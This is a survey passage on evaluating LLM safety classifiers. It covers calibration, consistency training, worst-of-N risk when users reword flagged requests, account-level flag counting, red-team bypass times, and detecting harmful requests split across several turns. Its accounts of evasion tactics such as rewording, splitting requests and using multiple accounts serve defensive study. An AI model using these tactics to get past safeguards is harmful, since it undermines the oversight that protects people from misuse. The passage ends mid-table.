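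One could also give each prompt its own threshold, as Punjabi did in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*. At their default thresholds, the five guards tested flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts, which came from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. Punjabi then used each prompt's paraphrases to set its threshold, which brought the false-positive rate to between 11% and 23%. But recall on a set of harmful requests fell from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Four of the five guards ended up with recall of 10% to 14%, hardly above their false-positive rates. The scores from those four evidently contained too little information for a better threshold to help much.

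### Why better calibration leaves the verdicts unchanged

Since misplaced thresholds cause some of the misses, recalibrating the scores might seem to be the natural remedy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts texts into bins by the guard's confidence, which is the probability the guard assigns to its own verdict, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

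Here Bₘ is one of the M bins and n is the number of texts. If a guard is 95% confident about the 100 texts in a bin and right about 80 of them, that bin's error is 15 percentage points.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured this calibration error for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (a guard called MD-Judge). Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. A model with a good F1 could still be poorly calibrated, as WildGuard was on a set of disguised requests, where it had an F1 of 92.8 and a calibration error of 34.9%.

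The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T:

$$p_T=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. With T = 5, for instance, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.31. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

Temperature scaling works well when the examples used to fit the temperature resemble the texts in use. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four dedicated guards on about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and fitting one temperature for each model reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others, with much smaller gains. Llama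 Guard 3's average calibration error fell from 24.0% to 22.0% for replies and stayed at 16.1% for requests.

Temperature scaling can't change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5. It divides a score's log-odds by a positive number, which doesn't change their sign, and the sign determines whether the score is above or below 0.5. Scaling also keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) confirms this for two detectors of prompt injection, a technique in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Scaling roughly halved their calibration error, but they still flagged 38% and 47% of harmless texts that resembled attacks, the same as before.

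The same goes for label flips, although the rates by confidence band can suggest otherwise. After temperature scaling, ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate fell from 50% to 3% in the ambiguous band and from 30% to 1% on average over the three bands, but no verdicts changed. Scaling had moved replies with stable verdicts from the confidently safe band into the ambiguous one, where they lowered the share of flips. When Pinneri and Louizos instead divided the replies at 0.5, the flip rates before and after scaling were identical for all six guards.

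Calibration is also a poor guide to which errors a model makes. Of the five models Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, but it missed 54% of harmful texts. The dedicated guard models in the same comparison were better calibrated than the general-purpose models and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content outside their documented coverage.

Correcting a score shift requires adding a constant to the log-odds instead of dividing them. Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tried, does this by measuring the guard's bias on an input without content, such as a space, and subtracting that bias from every score. For requests, it reduced the average calibration error of five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. For replies, it raised Llama Guard 3's from 24.0% to 30.6%. Testing a guard on an empty input can show whether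 it generally leans toward one verdict, but not how far a particular style of writing moves its scores.

### Training a guard to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos therefore change the guard itself. They fine-tune it on sets of paraphrases so that all wordings in a set get nearly the same score, a method known as consistency training. It adjusts only a small number of added parameters and needs no labels. For n wordings with scores p₁ to pₙ, the loss is their mean absolute distance to a shared target:

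$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

Training moves every score toward the target p̂, so the target determines which verdict the guard learns to give consistently. The mean and median of the scores are the obvious choices. Pinneri and Louizos propose a third, which depends on whether the outliers lie above or below the other scores.

They first convert each score to log-odds, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. Scores of 0.98 and 0.998 are only 0.018 apart, but their log-odds differ by 2.3. Next they calculate Bowley's skewness from the three quartiles of the log-odds:

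$$S=\frac{Q_3+Q_1-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

A clearly negative S means that a few wordings score much lower than the rest. The target is then the 75th percentile, which lies among the higher scores. A clearly positive S means that a few wordings score much higher, and the target is the 25th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 60th percentile, slightly on the side of flagging. (On the original scale of safety scores, these percentiles are the 25th, 75th and 40th.)

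Suppose that five wordings of an unsafe reply score 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard catches three and misses two. The quartiles are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80, or −2.20, 0.41 and 1.39 in log-odds, which gives

$$S=\frac{1.39-2.20-2\times 0.41}{1.39+2.20}\approx-0.45$$

The low scores are the outliers, so the target is 0.80, and training raises the scores of the two missed wordings. Training toward the mean of the five scores, 0.49, would move all five to just below the threshold, so the guard would be consistent but miss every wording.

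Averaging made the guards in the experiment more lenient in much the same way. Before training, most of the replies they flagged had at least one paraphrase that they passed, while few of the replies they passed had a paraphrase that they flagged. Averaging therefore lowered many high scores and raised few low ones. After training toward the mean, some guards no longer gave any text a confidently unsafe score, so no flip rate could be calculated for that band. The mean usually produced the lowest flip rates of the three targets, but it lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of replies with human labels, by about 1% relative to the untrained guards. The median also lowered accuracy, and only the skew-based target raised it.

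*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports an extreme case of misleading consistency in models that answer questions about medical images. The model with the lowest flip rate, 1.5%, gave consistent answers that did not depend on the image in 98.5% of cases. Someone who looked only at flip rates would have picked that model as the most reliable.

The skew-based target doesn't prevent this outcome either, because it still follows the majority of the wordings. If the five scores were 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90, the one wording the guard caught would be the outlier, and the target would be 0.08. Without labels, training can't correct a mistake the guard makes on most wordings, and will make the guard repeat it on the rest.

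### What the training achieved

The next table shows the results with the skew-based target. Accuracy and calibration error are for BeaverTails.

| Guard | Average flip rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
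| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

Five of the six guards became more accurate, by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Temperature scaling could not have produced this gain, because it doesn't change any verdicts. But ShieldGemma 2B, whose flip rate fell the most, was still wrong about more than half of the replies.

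The training improved calibration by up to 35% in the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but worsened it in both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated. Pinneri and Louizos see a deeper connection between consistency and calibration, but the Granite results are evidence against a general rule. Combining the training with temperature scaling still reduced the larger Granite model's calibration error to 0.045.

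Each average flip rate is the unweighted mean of the rates for the three bands, so the few confidently unsafe replies count as much as the many confidently safe ones. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the true share of replies with a flip must have been far lower than the 44.5% average. The paper reports an average of 24.7% for the same guard after training, but the separate figures for the three bands average 27.8%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

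After training, the flip rate among flagged replies fell in all six guards, for example from 79% to 37% in Llama Guard 3 1B and from 59% to 50% in the 8B version. Among replies that the guards passed, it rose in five of the six. In Llama Guard 3 8B it rose only from 0.54% to 1.59%, but this group of replies is much larger, so the total number of flips may have gone up. If there were 2,000 passed replies and 22 flagged ones, both before and after training, flips would fall from 13 to 11 among the flagged replies and rise from 11 to 32 among the passed ones. An operator might accept this because the additional flips are paraphrases that the guard now flags, but the training did not simply make the guard more consistent.

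Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on four styles that were absent from the training data: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Before training, the flip rate among confidently safe replies was between 6% and 49% for these styles, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. An unusual style alone could evidently make a guard label a harmless-looking reply unsafe.

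Training reduced most of these flips. The flip rate for confidently unsafe replies fell in every guard, including from 58% to 37% in Llama Guard 3 8B and from 85% to 27% in the 1B version. For confidently safe replies, it fell in three guards and rose in the other three, from 6.5% to 10.0% in Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the 1B version and from 18.9% to 26.9% in Granite Guardian 8B. Granite Guardian 8B also got slightly worse on ambiguous replies.

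The larger improvements on ordinary paraphrases may partly reflect the experiment's design. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the guards could have adapted to its phrasing. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge this risk and recommend testing on paraphrases written by people.

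## Why many attempts matter more than average accuracy

An average miss rate measures how often an unsafe request gets through when someone sends it once, in one wording. Someone who rewords the request each time the classifier flags it needs only one version to get through, so their success depends far more on whether the classifier misses any version they try than on its average miss rate.

### At least one miss in N tries

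Let q be the chance that a classifier misses a randomly chosen wording of an unsafe request. If the tries are independent, the classifier flags all N of them with probability (1−q)^N, so the chance of at least one miss is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

A classifier with 98% recall misses 2% of harmful requests. If each rewording of a request independently has a 2% chance of being missed, the chance that the classifier misses at least one is 18% in 10 attempts and 64% in 50.

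The chance that at least one of many attempts gets through depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Different wordings of the same request share a topic and a purpose, so a classifier that flags one will probably flag the next. In the extreme case, 2% of requests pass in every wording and the rest never pass. The average miss rate is still 2%, and the chance of at least one miss stays at 2% whether a request is tried 50 times or 5,000.

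Real classifiers presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, with a different q for each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model such variation in chatbots with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α+β). If the tries on each request are independent given that request's own q, the chance of at least one miss is

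$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the mean miss rate is again 2%, but about 61% of requests have a miss rate below 0.1% and about 6% have one above 10%. The first factor in the product is 4.9/5, the 98% chance that the classifier flags the first try. Later factors are closer to 1 because each flag is evidence that the classifier rarely misses that request. After 49 flags, the chance of a miss on the 50th try is 0.19%.

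| Tries | Same 2% for every request | Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 2% of requests always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 7.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 42% | 2% |

All three columns have the same average, so an operator can't tell from the average which one applies. The average can also rank two classifiers the wrong way round. A classifier that misses each request 1% of the time has half the average miss rate of one that always misses 2% of requests and never misses the others. But after 50 independent tries at each request, the first will have missed about 40% of requests at least once, and the second still only 2%. Feng, Liu and colleagues observed a similar reversal when they compared two ways of testing a chatbot: the one that succeeded less often on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

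They also used their model to predict, from 100 tries per request, the share of requests with at least one success in 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. But the fitted α and β describe one set of requests and one test set-up, so a developer would have to estimate them again for another.

A guard can get better at withstanding many attempts without becoming more accurate on average. Consistency training, which teaches a guard to give paraphrases of the same text similar scores, moves the guard's results toward those in the last column of the table.

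### Reporting the worst of N

A robustness test should therefore report the share of requests for which the classifier flagged all N wordings, and state N. Tests of chatbots and agents already do something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results by number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every attempt. This test covers the model alone, without OpenAI's production classifiers. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports the share of tasks with no safety violations in any of five attempts. For graded answers, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) takes the lowest score among k answers to each case and averages these scores over 60 cases.

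*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the share of prompts without a failure fell for every model it tested with more attempts per prompt. This is expected because, apart from chance variation, extra attempts can only lower that share. A change in how the models rank is more informative. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports such a change among models that were hard to tell apart with few attempts per prompt, and some models with modest benchmark scores were comparatively stable.

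The label flip rate is also a worst-of-N figure, because a single changed verdict counts the whole set of paraphrases as flipped. If each paraphrase has an independent 2% chance of changing a guard's verdict, the flip rate is 9.6% for sets of five paraphrases and 33% for sets of twenty. Flip rates from sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same guard.

There is a correction. If the guard flagged c of the n wordings of an unsafe request, the chance that it flagged all of k wordings drawn at random from them is

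$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Averaging this over requests gives a figure for k tries from any collection with at least k wordings per request. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the formula for agents. In its example, an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, which gives a 2.2% chance of succeeding in all of k = 8 tries. But an agent whose true success rate is 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The estimate is right on average but very noisy for a single task when k is close to n, the number of trials. In the same example, 9 successes would have given 20%, and 10 would have given 100%. Developers therefore need many requests, and preferably several times more wordings than k.

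Worst-of-N figures also accumulate labelling errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 chatbot answers to each of 50 unchanged requests. Inspection by hand found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests, while three automatic graders gave figures of 50%, 80% and 100%. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful and its errors are independent, it will report at least one failure in 63% of sets of 100 safe answers. Paraphrase sets have the same problem, because a larger set is more likely to include a paraphrase whose meaning has changed enough to deserve a different verdict. One safeguard is to check every apparent miss by hand. Another is to report an average over the worst cases, as *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does with the worst fifth of runs, so that the result depends less on any single run.

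A test report needs to give both the worst-of-N result and the average, because a reader also cannot calculate the average from the worst of N. If 21 of the 50 requests, each tried 100 times, got at least one harmful answer, the total could be anywhere from 21 harmful answers in 5,000 (0.4%) to 2,100 (42%).

### Counting flags

Repeated tries leave a record, though, and an operator who counts the flags can act on it. With q = 2% and independent tries, a person can expect (1−q)/q = 49 flags before the first miss. If the operator suspends the account at the fifth flag, the person has at most five tries to find a miss, and the chance of finding one is 9.6%, compared with 64% for 50 tries. In the Beta example, the chance within five tries is 7.2%, and half of the requests would still not have passed after 4,500 tries.

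Providers enforce such rules but publish few numbers about them. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 system card that accounts reaching certain risk thresholds may go to automated and sometimes human review. The consequences range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension or a ban, and the thresholds vary by product. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole business. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, a confirmed violation can block that identifier from its models, and after repeated violations the whole organisation can lose access. Anthropic also lists repeated policy violations as a reason for banning an account.

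The calculation assumes one account per person. Someone with ten accounts and five tries on each has 50 tries, which brings the chance of a miss back to 64%. Flag counting therefore depends on how well the operator can recognise the same person across accounts. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it may extend a ban to a user's other accounts and that it tries to detect new ones.

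Suspending accounts that collect several flags also catches some harmless users. If an operator suspends anyone with five flags in 100 messages, and the classifier flags 1% of harmless messages at random, about 0.34% of harmless users would lose their accounts over 100 messages, or 3,400 in a million. In practice, false positives concentrate on people whose work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security specialists. A harmless user with a false-positive rate of 10% would have a 98% chance of suspension.

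Temporary extra checks are a milder response that reduces the damage. On a help page about GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that many risky-looking requests in a short period can trigger such checks on everything the account sends. These can still disrupt legitimate work. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, someone doing diabetes research complains of a delay at every turn and an occasional block on harmless requests. That is one person's account, but OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and offers vetted researchers a separate route to more permissive access.

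Public figures on bans don't show how often such rules go wrong. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the six months after that (July 2026 update). These totals include bans for any reason, such as use from unsupported regions, so the eightfold rise in the last period may not reflect more attempts at misuse. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals. But the great majority of banned users never appealed, and the share of them banned by mistake is unknown.

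Counting flags doesn't protect classifiers that anyone can download, which include most of the guards compared in earlier sections. People can run a copy on their own computers, where no operator sees the flags. An operator who uses a public guard unchanged should assume that others may already know its weak spots, and has reason to add a second, private classifier.

### Testers' time

Official testers measure how hard safeguards are to defeat in hours of expert work. They usually look for a universal bypass, one approach that works across a range of harmful requests. Attempts on different requests are then not independent, which helps the attacker, because someone who has found such an approach for one request needs little further search for the next. The times below are for whole systems, which combine classifiers with refusal training and other measures.

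The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's. The institute has found a universal bypass for every system it has tested. It attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its robustness (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

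Each of the two times comes from a single search, and search times vary widely by chance. If every minute of work has the same chance of success, two equally strong systems would produce a ratio of 40 or more in the same direction about once in 41 comparisons. The improvement is therefore probably real, but a 95% interval for its size would run from roughly 1 to 1,600.

Protection is also uneven within a system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

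In 2026, the institute took six hours to find a bypass for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four outside firms found no bypass that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some weaknesses, which it then addressed. One part of its automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

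A test that finds no misses is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries it included. If N independent tries produce no misses, testers can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/N. For example, 300 tries without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 1%, and at that rate someone making 300 independent tries would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

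*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the same automated tests on four leading models to estimate the cost of finding an approach that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for under $300. The tests found no such approach for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume that the searcher has FAR.AI's tools but little skill. With expertise, the number of successful approaches against some models rose tenfold.

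The hours and dollars an attack takes matter only relative to what the attacker is willing to spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could make that comparison. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they take. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a time penalty instead. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. If each try independently has a q = 2% chance of being missed and the developer suspends accounts at the fifth flag, an attacker would lose about nine accounts on average before the first miss. If each replacement took a day, the suspension rule would add about nine days.

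The developer then shifts an estimate of how likely a person is to cause serious harm after a given time:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here p_pre is the chance of success without safeguards, p_post is the chance with them, r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests a person makes per day and E(r) is the extra time spent getting past safeguards. If 30 days of work without safeguards would give a 10% chance of success, and safeguards add 60 days, reaching the same 10% chance takes 90 days. Safeguards lower the risk to the extent that people give up before then. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model is also hard to apply where a few answers would be enough to cause serious harm, because a person needs to get past the safeguards only a few times and the developer may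 have no time to respond.

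## Requests whose harm is spread over several messages

A reworded request still fits into one message, but a user can also divide a request over several. A classifier that reads the messages one at a time can label each one correctly and still miss the harmful request they form together.

Suppose a school runs a homework helper that may write sample paragraphs but not a pupil's whole essay. A pupil asks for an introduction about volcanoes, then a paragraph on lava, then one on ash, then a conclusion. The rules allow each request, but the four answers together make a whole essay, which the rules forbid.

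### The highest single score and the joint score

Let x₁ to x_T be the messages, f the score of a single message and τ the threshold. A classifier that reads one message at a time flags the conversation if any message scores above τ, so only the highest score matters. Let F be the score of all the messages read together, on the same scale. The classifier misses a divided request when

$$\max_{1\le t\le T} f(x_t)\;\le\;\tau\;<\;F(x_1,\dots,x_T)$$

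In the homework example, each message might score 0.1 and the whole conversation 0.9. A threshold below 0.1 would flag the pupil, but also everyone who asks for a single sample paragraph. Adding up the four scores would not work either, because a pupil who asks for one paragraph on each of four unrelated subjects gets the same total. The separate scores don't show whether the paragraphs belong to one essay, so the remedy has to change what the classifier reads.

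*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, but also requires that the risk be detectable with some score based on the conversation history. This excludes conversations whose purpose nobody could recognise from the transcript.

Surrounding messages can matter even when nobody has deliberately divided a request. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) notes that the same chat message can be harmless in one conversation and part of grooming in another. An operator also cannot rely on the answering model to notice the harm. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three models responded safely to most first messages, but the share of safe responses fell to as low as 15% in longer conversations.

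### Reading the whole conversation at every turn

The simplest remedy is to give the classifier the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives. It computes a single score for all of it, and the operator can step in before the model answers. *TRACE* similarly adapts Llama Guard 3, but runs the guard after each reply and replaces any reply it flags with a refusal. The moderator in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) also reads the whole conversation, but it writes a warning for the assistant's next turn instead of blocking that turn.

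Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much access to the conversation history improves monitoring. They had a language model simulate an AI agent working on 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. The monitors were language models that rated suspicion from 1 to 10, with a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless tasks. A monitor given only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, while one given the whole conversation caught 96%. The first monitor presumably did so well because an agent has to carry out the harmful step at some point, and that step often looks suspicious by itself.

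The monitor given the whole history often flagged tasks early. For each harmful task, Pramod and colleagues marked a window from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. Only 17% of the harmful tasks were first flagged inside this window. Most early flags came just before it, on the user's message, which is a reasonable place to intervene. But others came on preparatory steps, and in one of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, the conversation contained nothing harmful yet, though ordinary recall counts such a flag as a success.

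A classifier that sees a whole conversation may still fail to combine its parts. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied picture stories whose images look ordinary separately but together convey hatred of a group. For each story, they wrote a harmless counterpart with much the same setting and characters. They then gave existing detectors all the panels of 969 hateful and 990 harmless stories, either joined into one image or as a set. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 7% of the hateful stories, Llama Guard 4 caught 1%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, caught about two thirds. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe a joined image before judging it, recall rose from 67% to 80% and the false-positive rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3%.

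They also used Gemini to check the accumulated text prompts before the generator drew each new image. It caught 107 of 110 hateful sequences and wrongly flagged 2 of 110 harmless ones. The longer history may not explain the whole improvement, because text may be easier to judge than pictures. Two false alarms in 110 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%.

Extra context can even make a detector worse. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe, a detector that calculates the gradient, the direction in which a model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to comply with a prompt. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the direction typical of unsafe prompts. They scored every run of W consecutive user messages and kept the highest result, which is the highest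 single-message score when W = 1 and the joint score when all messages are joined. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing 537 human-written attack conversations from 2,000 real conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs.

| Model whose gradients GradSafe reads | 1 message | 2 | 3 | 7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.810 | 0.787 | 0.761 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.573 | 0.555 | 0.591 |

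Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline on Llama to dilution. If gradients simply added up, a message whose gradient pointed exactly in the unsafe direction would have a cosine of 1 with that direction. Adding three messages with equally strong gradients, at right angles to the first and to each other, would lower the cosine to 1/√4, or 0.5. But on Qwen, the full history did best, though no setting worked well.

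The attack conversations also help to explain the result. In 146 of the 537, the tactic was a direct request, so a single message probably revealed the purpose. On 149 automated conversations in which the attack had demonstrably succeeded, single-message scoring on Llama had an AUROC of 0.502, no better than guessing, and three-message windows had 0.305. Much of the evidence in those conversations was in the model's replies, which GradSafe does not read, so detecting it requires an exchange classifier.

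### Encoding each turn separately

Processing the whole conversation at once also takes a lot of computation. Language models compare each token with every other token, so 24 turns of 256 tokens require about 37.7 million comparisons per layer when encoded together, compared with about 1.6 million when encoded separately.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier that uses this saving. The first stage converts each message or reply into one vector for the whole turn and one for each token. The second stage compares the turn vectors, accounting for their order and speaker, and also uses the token vectors so that a telling phrase is not lost in the turn's average. It returns the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, in which a user manipulates a model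 into giving harmful content.

On 14,038 conversations, the classifier had 92.1% recall and a 2.8% false-positive rate, compared with 78.3% and 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Replacing the second stage with a plain average of the turn vectors lowered recall to 75.6% and raised the false-positive rate to 4.6%, so comparing the turns helped. A baseline that joined turns into one text had 36.2% recall, but it used a different model and read only the last four turns, so its low recall isn't evidence against reading whole conversations.

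These figures are weak evidence about divided requests. Only 94 of the 5,856 jailbreak conversations come from a source that splits requests into parts, and most of the others use different tactics. About four fifths of the harmless conversations come from four collections that also supplied training data for the classifier, which gave it an advantage over Claude. The harmful conversations come mostly from other sources, so the classifier may also have learned to recognise the collections, as Fomin's probes may have.

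The classifier keeps only the last 24 turns and cuts each one off at 256 tokens, so it omits the first six turns of a 30-turn conversation. An operator could run it after every user message, but Hu, Salih and colleagues tested it on whole conversations with only the final reply removed, so their results don't show how early it would flag a harmful conversation.

### Summaries and running scores

A classifier can also carry a summary forward instead of the messages:

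$$m_t=U(m_{t-1},x_t),\qquad s_t=g(m_t)$$

Here mₜ is the summary after turn t, U updates it with the new turn xₜ, and g converts it into a score. The input stays about the same size however long the conversation gets, and the operator can act after any message. *DeepContext* (2026) records the user's intent as a list of 2,048 numbers that it passes from turn to turn. *OnePred* (2026), which predicts a user's next question rather than detecting harm, keeps its record as text and never rereads earlier messages.

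A summary fails if it leaves out a detail that becomes important later. The fourth request looks as harmless as the first if the homework helper's summary is "wants help with writing", but it stands out if the summary is "has three paragraphs of a volcano essay". Summaries can also keep too much. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies agents whose users change what they want, and warns that a compressed history may keep conclusions based on something the user no longer wants. In a safety classifier, the same fault could keep a user under suspicion after they had explained or abandoned a doubtful question.

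Other designs carry a risk score from one turn to the next. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik calculate three signals after each turn: how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. A weighted sum of these signals had an AUROC of only 0.60 on 240 test conversations of equal length, half of them harmful. In one group the AUROC was 0.16, because the harmless conversations were about famous historical people and mentioned more names than the harmful ones. A small neural network trained on the signals and a few other features reached 0.99, but GPT-4o-mini separated harmful from harmless conversations perfectly by reading the whole transcript.

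Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, need no training because they instruct existing language models to act as judges. One judge rates the current message from 1 to 5, which gives Rᵢ. A second decides whether the conversation so far has a harmful purpose, and a third whether the model's last reply may help someone cause harm. The score for turn i is

$$F_i=R_i+\left(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha h_{i-1}^2+\beta r_{i-1}^2}$$

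where h and r are the second and third judges' verdicts from the previous turn, equal to a constant γ if the judge is concerned and 0 otherwise. The factor in parentheses gives the history its full weight when the current message looks harmless and none when it already has the highest rating. If the score has not fallen over three turns, THRD adds a fixed penalty. The model answers normally up to a score of 2.0 and cautiously up to 3.5. Above 3.5 it refuses, and then refuses everything else in that conversation.

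Suppose α and β are 1 and γ is 2. A message rated 2 scores 2.0 if neither judge flags a concern, 3.5 if one does and 4.1 if both do, so the same message can get a normal answer, a cautious one or a refusal. A message with the lowest rating, 1, scores 3.8 if both judges flag a concern, so history alone can cause a refusal.

Against an automated attacker with up to seven turns, THRD reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama 3 8B from 86.7% to 1.6%. The share rose to 26.1% without the history judge and to 25.4% without the rating of the current message. However, THRD's first refusal came within two turns in 91% of these attacks, and Ma and colleagues expect more gradual attacks to be harder to catch. The third judge also runs only after the reply has been sent, so it can't stop a reply that completes the harm. The judging takes a total of 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single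 graphics card, mostly to analyse the history.

### What the tests count as unsafe and as harmless

Some datasets label a conversation unsafe if the user tried to get harmful content, others only if the model supplied it. A classifier that acts before the model answers should catch attempts, but a dataset that counts only successes may omit failed attempts or label them harmless. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on copies of harmful tasks in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, but an operator who wants to know about attempts might count them as correct.

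Mixing single-message requests with multi-message conversations can distort a result. Sheta and colleagues started 200 automated conversations, but 51 failed for technical reasons and contained only the original harmful request, in a single message. Including those 51 would have raised the single-message AUROC from 0.502 to 0.586.

| Study | Unsafe examples | Harmless examples | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
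| Hu, Salih and colleagues | Successes in training; attempts or successes in the test, depending on the source | 8,182 conversations, including 278 written to be long | 2 to 102 turns, of which the classifier reads the last 24 |
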